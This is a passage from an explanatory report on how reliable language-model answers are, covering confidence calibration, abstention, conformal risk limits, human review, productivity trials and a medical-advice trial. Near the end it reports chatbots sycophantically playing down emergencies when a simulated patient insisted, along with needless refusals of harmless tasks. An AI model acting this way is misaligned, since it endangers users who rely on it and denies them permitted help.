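To send doubtful refunds to staff, the company has to identify them before paying them. It can ask the model how confident it is, or have a person or a separate program predict from the request whether the model will get it right.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "£10" takes two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 95%, the answer has a probability of about 86%. This probability is a crude guide to whether the answer is true. Long answers get low probabilities because they are long, and a model may split its probability between "£10" and "ten pounds" even though they mean the same thing. Some companies that sell access to their models don't reveal token probabilities.

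An operator can also instruct the model to add a number from 0 to 100 for how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the model generates the number just as it generates the rest of its text, and it may write "95" after almost every answer.

Agreement among repeated answers is a third signal. The software sends the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "£10" and "ten pounds" count as agreement, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Like majority voting, the method misses any mistake the model makes every time.

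Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They need questions with known answers to train it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its origin, a confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration concerns whether the numbers match the success rates. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

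calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, while random scores would give about 0.5.

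The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets its best score by reporting its real chance of success. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

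Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first reports 80% confidence on every question. The second reports 95% on 80 questions, getting 76 right, and 20% on the other 20, getting 4 right. The third gets the same questions right as the second but reports 99% instead of 95%, and 90% instead of 20%.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
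| Reports 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| Reports 99% or 90% | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0.17 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator decide which answers to check. The third model is badly overconfident and has a slightly worse Brier score than the first, yet its scores are much more useful. After comparing them with past results, the operator could read "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 20%, which would make the third model as good as the second. Rescaling like this can fix calibration but not discrimination, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

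This also affects how to read agents' predictability scores, which are 1 minus the Brier score. The most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker succeeds 80% of the time and has a predictability of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence after every task.

### Answering only the confident cases

If a score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, an operator can set a threshold and withhold every answer that scores below it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error. Researchers now call it selective answering and measure it by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

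The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions don't mean much separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but we can't tell which abstains better, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

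If a system would get a share r of all questions wrong, answers a share c of them, and a share d of the withheld answers would have been wrong, then

risk = (r − (1 − c) × d) / c

The second model in the table above has r = 20%. If the operator withholds the model's 20 low-confidence answers, 16 of which are wrong, d is 80% and the risk falls to 5%. Withholding 20 answers at random would leave the risk at 20%.

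Real models sort their answers less neatly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the facts it needed to answer a question, rated its confidence in each fact, and answered only if its average confidence reached a threshold. The table shows results averaged across the models.

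| Confidence required | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary step-by-step prompting) | 100% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 10.3% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% changed almost nothing, because the models rated few questions in that range. At 90%, each model withheld about 100 answers, but roughly 69 of those would have been right, so the operator loses about two right answers for every wrong one avoided. The method also needs three model calls per question instead of one.

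Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm an error does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a system as

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

where t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. With Şenol's figures, the 90% setting beats answering everything only if t is above about 67%, which means that a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. That seems likely for refunds, but less likely for a question about opening hours.

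### What a conformal guarantee covers

A threshold that worked on past questions may not work on the next ones. Conformal methods set the threshold so that an operator can limit future errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the task as meeting a risk limit while answering as many questions as possible.

In a simple version, the billing company collects n past questions with known answers and decides that at most a share α of customers may get a wrong answer. It then lowers the threshold as far as it can while

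(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where w is the number of past questions that would get a wrong answer. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, w can be at most 49. The chance that the next customer gets a wrong answer is then no more than 5%.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the assistant gets the new question wrong too. Even then, at most 50 of the 1,000 questions, old and new, have wrong answers. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being among the 50 is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, but if the score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, the assistant will have to decline many more questions.

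The 5% is a share of all questions, so an assistant that answers only half of them could be wrong in 10% of its answers. Limiting the risk among answered questions is harder, because raising the threshold can increase that risk as well as reduce it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits it by calculating a statistical upper bound on the risk at each candidate threshold, with a correction for having tried several.

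The guarantee no longer holds when new questions stop resembling the old ones. Suppose plan-change questions make up 10% of the company's requests, and the assistant gets 30% of them wrong but only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 4.8%, within the limit. If a price rise pushes plan-change questions up to 40% of requests, the rate rises to 13.2%, although neither the assistant nor the threshold has changed. A new tariff or a replacement model can also make past results an unreliable guide to future ones, and the formula doesn't detect this.

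Even before the price rise, customers asking about plan changes were getting wrong answers at six times the 5% limit, because the guarantee covers only the average over all requests. Group-conditional methods apply the limit to each group of requests separately. If every group's error rate stays below 5%, so does the rate for any mixture of them, so a shift towards plan-change questions can't push the overall rate above the limit. A change within a group can still do so, and the company needs labelled examples from every group. With fewer than 19 from a group, it can't meet a 5% limit there without declining every request, since 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples, is above 5%.

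### How well current models abstain

Zong and colleagues tested whether instructions alone can make a model abstain on the right questions. They prompted models to state their confidence, told them how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would be scored, and gave them principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and the models had to answer from memory. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered, then the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

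| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97 / 53.3 | 99.9 / 44.4 | 96.3 / 68.3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0 / 22.0 | 70.4 / 32.5 | 0.2 / 12.1 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4 / 32.3 | 70.6 / 33.0 | 44.7 / 57.1 |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56.4 / 35.5 | 70.6 / 32.2 | 44.7 / 51.5 |

When told to admit uncertainty, Gemini declined about 30% of the questions and Llama declined nearly all of them. The full prompt helped Llama most, while GPT-5 mini did better with a simple cutoff on its stated confidence. With either method, about a third of the answers from GPT-5 mini and Gemini were still wrong.

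The models also responded oddly to the announced points. Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering made sense only above 99% confidence, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points lowered that share to 28.5%. An operator who writes "errors are extremely costly" into the instructions should check whether this changes the model's behavior.

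Developers can instead train a model to abstain, as in the experiments with rewards for "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three open models and three sets of factual questions. They took a model trained with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Then they set thresholds on the original model so that it answered the same share of questions as the trained one.

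The trained model made fewer errors partly because the answers it gave were right more often. It was no better at choosing which answers to withhold than a threshold based on semantic entropy. Of the answers the model withheld, 84% would have been wrong, compared with 85% for the semantic entropy threshold and 59% for one based on token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a probe with a threshold to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, this combination's risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its lead over two other abstention-training methods was 8.1 and 9.4 points. The combination is also easier to adjust, which may matter more than the 1.5 points. An operator can move the threshold in seconds, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers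 retrained the model with different rewards.

The best signal also varies with the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered only the half of a set of school science questions on which it was most confident. Its risk was 46.2% when confidence was measured by average token probability and 32.1% when the model checked its own answers. A larger Qwen model was tested on questions about misconceptions, answering the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. Its risk was higher with self-checking (39.5%) than with the summed log-probabilities of its tokens (37.5%). The billing company would have to compare the signals on its own customers' questions.

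### What later training does to confidence

Pretraining tends to make a model's token probabilities fairly well calibrated, but later training often undoes this. To make models helpful, developers have people compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that this training ruins calibration, and note that developers have usually penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain.

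Reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems that software can check, has a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%. Its accuracy improved, but the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

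The reward explains much of this. If a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, its average reward rises as it moves probability from its other answers to the right one, and is highest when a single right answer has all the probability. A model trained to concentrate probability this way may also put nearly all of it on one answer to a new problem, even when that answer is wrong.

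Developers can reward honest confidence as well. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method, RLCR, in which the model states a confidence with each answer and the reward takes both into account. It subtracts a Brier penalty from the ordinary reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy. They show mathematically that, when a model is overconfident, the adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning for a right answer and, separately, the confidence statement for matching the results, including the share of several attempts at the same problem that succeeded. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy was about the same as with ordinary reasoning training. The remaining gap between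 stated confidence and actual accuracy, 13 percentage points on average, is still large for anyone using stated confidence to set a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training for accuracy weakened models' own confidence signals, but a probe fitted afresh to the trained model could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The information therefore seems to remain in the model even when its probabilities and statements no longer reflect it. Operators of closed models can't use such a probe, so they depend on the developer's efforts, which have had mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents were better calibrated, but had become better at telling their successes from their failures only on customer service tasks, not on GAIA.

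### Can people foresee the errors?

People who delegate work to a model usually assume that it will manage whatever they find easy. Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption in 2024 on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text editing, such as rearranging a schedule. Volunteers estimated how hard the tasks were for people, and the researchers classified the models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and replies that weren't answers.

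The earliest models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. This made them predictable, since nobody would use them for arithmetic. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", which a user would never think to check.

Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more right answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding hardly any, but often gave wrong answers instead. Errors became more common as tasks got harder for people, so human expectations were some guide to where the models would fail. But the models were not reliably correct at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of even the easiest ones correctly. Avoidance did not rise with difficulty the way errors did.

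A second group of volunteers judged the models' outputs and often accepted wrong answers as right. The volunteers judged reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Most weren't experts, and specialists might have caught more errors. Still, the result suggests that it is risky for a company to rely on customers to notice a wrong bill.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. The best models now rarely fail simple prompts such as those in Humanity's First Exam, although the prompts that are hard for them still differ from those that are hard for people. Avoidance has also returned in some models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered nearly every PopQA question when they weren't told to be careful. Users therefore can't safely assume that an answer is correct just because the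 model didn't avoid the question.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Several of the same researchers have since tried to replace human intuition with measurement. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers correctly half the time.

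The scales help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative reasoning ability was about 4.5, while typical questions demand about level 2 in the first benchmark and level 4 or 5 in the second.

The researchers trained a separate program for each model, called an assessor, to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. The assessor receives only the question's ratings on the scales and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and it returns a probability of success. The table compares it with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. The figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

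| Questions tested | AUROC, demand ratings | Calibration error, demand ratings | AUROC, trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks absent from training | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Predicting a model's average score for every question would give an AUROC of 0.5, as with the model that always reports 80%. The demand ratings do much better, and hold up better than the language model on unfamiliar material. A third method, based on numerical representations of the words in each question, fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing.

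With an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor still misranks a question the model will get right against one it will get wrong a quarter of the time. Its calibration error stays small, so it can predict how many questions in a new batch the model will get wrong much better than it can predict which ones. An operator can use it to decide how many staff to schedule, but not to decide which answers can go out unchecked.

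*Microsoft's ADeLe*, a summary of the method by one of the institutions involved, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. This figure is probably an AUROC reported as accuracy. The study's AUROCs for the two models are 0.88 and 0.87, and they apply to familiar tasks.

Stronger reasoning models were harder to predict. In the 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the assessor too few failures at the top of the scales to learn from, and they plan to extend the scales upwards. Current models are far more capable than o1, so the problem has presumably got worse.

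An assessor appeals to operators because it works before the model has produced anything and needs no access to the model's internals. Training one took four seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model. Zhou and colleagues argue that models' own uncertainty estimates are no better than such outside predictions. The billing company could train an assessor on its past conversations and send questions straight to staff when the predicted chance of success is low.

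The assessor would miss some failures because the ratings describe only the question. A question about the late fee would be rated just as easy if nobody had uploaded the April price list. The assessor would also miss cases where the model fails on just one of several near-copies of a prompt, because all the copies would get almost the same ratings. Such failures were common in Humanity's First Exam.

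## Whether people are better off using the system

Suppose the billing company lets the assistant answer the questions that the assessor rates as easy. For the rest, the assistant drafts a reply and an employee checks it before sending it. The company gains from these drafts only if checking and repairing them takes less time than writing replies from scratch, and if few bad drafts get past the employee.

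### The cost of checking

If a draft takes d minutes to produce and c minutes to check, and the employee has to redo a share r of the drafts by hand at m minutes each, then

expected time = d + c + r × m

Suppose a reply takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With the system, drafting takes 2 minutes, checking takes 10, and a fifth of drafts have to be redone by hand, so the expected time is 18 minutes. The system saves time only if checking takes less than 22 minutes. If checking takes 25, the expected time is 33 minutes.

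The figure of 18 minutes per reply assumes that the employee catches every bad draft. Suppose a quarter of them get through, and each one later takes the company five hours of handling complaints and making corrections. The employee now redoes only 15% of drafts, so handling time falls from 18 minutes per reply to 16.5, but the missed errors add an average of 15 minutes per reply. A manager who measured only handling time would wrongly conclude that the company was saving time.

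People also make mistakes when they write replies themselves. If 2% of those replies contain an equally serious error, people are again better off using the tool.

| Situation | Minutes per reply with the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Check takes 10 minutes and catches everything | 18 | 30 |
| Check takes 25 minutes and catches everything | 33 | 30 |
| Check takes 10 minutes and misses a quarter of bad drafts | 31.5 | 30 |
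| The same, and people also make costly errors in 2% of their own replies | about 32 | 36 |

Some answers take much longer to check than others. An employee can compare a quoted fee with the price list in seconds, but checking an explanation of why a bill went up may mean working through both bills, which is most of the original job. A fairly accurate tool may therefore save no time on explaining bills, even though one that is often wrong can still save time on looking up fees.

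The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged the best AI agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's on only 15.8% of whole freelance projects. That agent used Claude Fable 5, and the best agent when the benchmark came out scored 2.5%. If a client had to redo all the other projects from scratch, the agent would save time only if drafting and checking took less than 15.8% of the time needed to do the work by hand, or about 95 minutes for a ten-hour project. In practice, many of the rejected projects probably contain usable parts.

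### Trials with experienced programmers

A controlled trial found, surprisingly, that AI tools slowed programmers down, even though programmers had been early and enthusiastic users of them. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

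Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers and the experts the researchers consulted had substantially overestimated how much the tools would help. Developers who know a project well can make many changes quickly by hand, so a draft that needs careful checking can save them little time.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, it shortened tasks by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

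The estimate for the returning developers has therefore changed direction, but neither of the new results rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than it measured. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up.

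METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), the newest result, avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants in its pilot had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

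Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not over working without AI. The results were also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a program. Still, if a few months of model development can nearly halve the human time a task needs, the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what programmers gain now.

#### More code, but not as much more software

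Even when an AI tool saves a programmer time, the company's customers may not benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes in work at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. This method assumes that work would have changed similarly in both groups without the tools.

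Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and code changes submitted for review by 23%. But the number of finished work items, such as a fixed bug or a newly released feature, rose by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Predicted work per item hadn't grown, so the firms weren't taking on bigger jobs.

Much of the gain disappeared in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. Suppose a feature used to take ten hours to write and five to review. If an agent halves the writing time but the review takes eight hours, the total falls only from 15 hours to 13.

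Another study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, found a similar pattern with larger increases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. Chen and Stratton suggest that their estimates are lower than others' partly because they count everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who don't use them.

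Some individuals may gain far more. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, made by roughly 500 contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models estimated those times, and nobody assigned the contributors to work with or without AI.

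A large saving on one task also doesn't mean that a person gets that much more done. In a note on estimating time savings, METR (2026) points out that people use AI mostly where they expect it to help, and sometimes for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building a nice-to-have tool. If an agent completes a ten-hour job in one hour, but the job was worth only half an hour of anyone's time, the user has lost half an hour.

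### Members of the public with medical questions

A programmer can usually check a model's answer by running the code, but someone asking about a sudden severe headache has no such test and may not know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

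Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind the choice. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

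When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

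The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss, about 26 percentage points on average, occurred before the model had given any useful answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants supplied more details later in seven of those 16. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

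The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 38.7% of conditions correct, so the participants couldn't pick out the good suggestions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that ordinary tests start with a case somebody has already put into words, so they don't measure what is lost when patients describe their own problem. Doctors draw out the facts by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that waits for patients to volunteer the facts skips a step that provides much of the information needed for a diagnosis.

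Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores showed no relationship to real people's scores on the same scenarios. Good marks on medical exam questions didn't predict users' success either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a topic while its users scored below 20%.

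The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such gains help users or only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well a person performs with it. The question affects many people, since 32% of US adults in a poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026) had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

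*CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures partly reflect how researchers set up the test. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages, and it strengthens the case for trials with real users, since a format that changes a model's answers in a test could also change them at home.

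### Trusting the model too much or too little

Researchers call accepting a false answer over-reliance and rejecting a true one under-reliance. The participants in Bean and colleagues' study seem to have done both. They left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned, and most of the conditions they did list were wrong. More trust in the model would have reduced the omissions but made the errors worse, so participants needed a way to tell which suggestions to trust.

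A language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. When a person writes clearly and in detail about a medicine, readers reasonably assume that the person knows the subject, but that assumption is unreliable for a model. One participant in the medical trial justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A displayed confidence score can help if it is well calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Otherwise, Rabanser and colleagues note, users will trust the system too much or defer unnecessarily. If a billing assistant shows "95% sure" beside every reply, an employee can't tell from the score which replies need closer checking, and may well check all of them less carefully.

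Wording that expresses doubt can reduce over-reliance. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. An operator could easily add such wording, but it has to appear mainly on answers that are more likely to be wrong. If every reply begins with "I'm not sure", customers will learn to skip the phrase, or will start checking fees that the system stated correctly.

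### When human review works

Organisations often respond to unreliable output by having a person approve it. Whether this improves the result depends on how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 90 times in 100. A reviewer who fixes half of the ten errors raises accuracy to 95%. If the same reviewer also changes 6% of the right answers to wrong ones, accuracy drops to 89.6%, slightly worse than with no reviewer.

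This can happen even to experts. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors who used a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and the model again did better by itself. Adding a qualified person to a capable model doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both. Neither result means that hospitals should remove the doctors, who also notice things that a written test case leaves out.

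Review works best when the reviewer has information that the model didn't use, or a quick way to test the answer. For example, an employee who has the customer's contract can catch a wrong fee. Because the assistant's drafts nearly always sound right, an employee who sees only a draft and the assistant's explanation has little way to tell whether the draft is correct.

The reviewer also needs time. In an eight-hour day, an employee can give 48 drafts ten minutes each. If the company sends the same employee 200 drafts a day, each gets less than two and a half minutes, and the employee ends up approving drafts without properly checking them. The firms Chen and Stratton studied apparently kept reviewing properly, since reviewers asked for more revisions, but their reviews became slower. A company that promises both careful human review and many times more output should be able to show how many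 reviewers it has added.

Better models can weaken review too. If a tenth of drafts are wrong, the employee finds an error several times a day and has good reason to stay alert. If only one in a thousand is wrong, weeks may pass without an error, and the employee will probably stop reading every line. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by occasionally slipping in drafts with known mistakes. The share they catch is far better evidence than a log in which somebody clicked "approve" on every case. The share of good drafts they reject is also worth recording. Reviewers who have to explain rejections but not approvals have an incentive to approve. For high-stakes cases, the company could ask reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the assistant's. This takes more time but records a judgement that the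 assistant hasn't influenced.

### What users complain about

Controlled trials cover only a few kinds of work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives a much wider, though less rigorous, view of the obstacles people face. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the answers, which could include several concerns from one person.

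Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" from an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong.

In a separate count of the benefits and harms people discussed anywhere in the interview, 37% mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, while 22% mentioned better decisions as a benefit. This was the only one of five such comparisons in which the harm came up more often. Of those who mentioned unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves. Half of the users mentioned saving time, while almost a fifth said they lost time to checking or got busier as expectations rose. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of better decision-making. This may be because they have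 to check their sources anyway.

All of these people were active Claude users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on AI because of its errors. The interview also asked about hopes before fears. Both probably make the results too favourable to AI. The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages, which depend on how the software sorted the answers.

#### Refusals and agreement

In the same interviews, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too agreeable. A needless refusal wastes the time a user spent asking and makes them rephrase the question or go elsewhere. It can also block a task the model could easily do, as when Anthropic's models refused some harmless puzzles in Humanity's First Exam. If the billing assistant refuses to discuss a dead relative's account because the request resembles fraud, a bereaved customer has to start again with a person.

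Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is harder for users to notice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma in more than 5,000 turns of conversation with simulated patients. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy or suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without adding any new medical facts, the chatbots played them down too and ended the conversation without further action.

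Simulated patients are an imperfect substitute for real ones, as the Oxford trial found, so the test can't establish how often this happens in practice, but it does identify a failure that customer feedback is likely to miss. *SIM-UT* cites evidence that people rate sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy, so a company that tunes its chatbot for satisfaction could be rewarding the dangerous behaviour. Adding explicit rules to the chatbots' instructions helped but wasn't enough, and the developers also had to change the software that routed messages around the model. The billing company would similarly need to make sure that a customer can't change a £10 entry in the price list by insisting on a £15 fee.

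#### Delay and lost context

To score how much an agent's time and cost vary, Rabanser and colleagues divide each one's standard deviation across repeated runs by its average, then calculate

resource consistency = exp(−average of these ratios)

A score of 1 means every run used the same amount. Suppose an agent settles a refund in one minute nine times out of ten and takes 11 minutes the tenth time. It averages two minutes, but the standard deviation is three minutes. If cost is proportional to time, the score is only 0.22. The company can't tell a waiting customer how long the refund will take, and it has to budget for the expensive runs. A time limit that passes slow cases to staff would cap the wait, but the company would then pay for some runs that produce nothing.

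In a long conversation, the model may lose information the user gave earlier, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the surrounding software may cut or condense the oldest messages. It could then quote the fee for private customers to someone who mentioned a business contract at the start. Even when the model still receives every message, further details can lead it to make mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model first gave correct suggestions and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more information. The billing company can avoid part of the problem by storing facts such as the contract type outside the conversation and giving them to the model with every message, so that the customer doesn't have to notice when they are missing.

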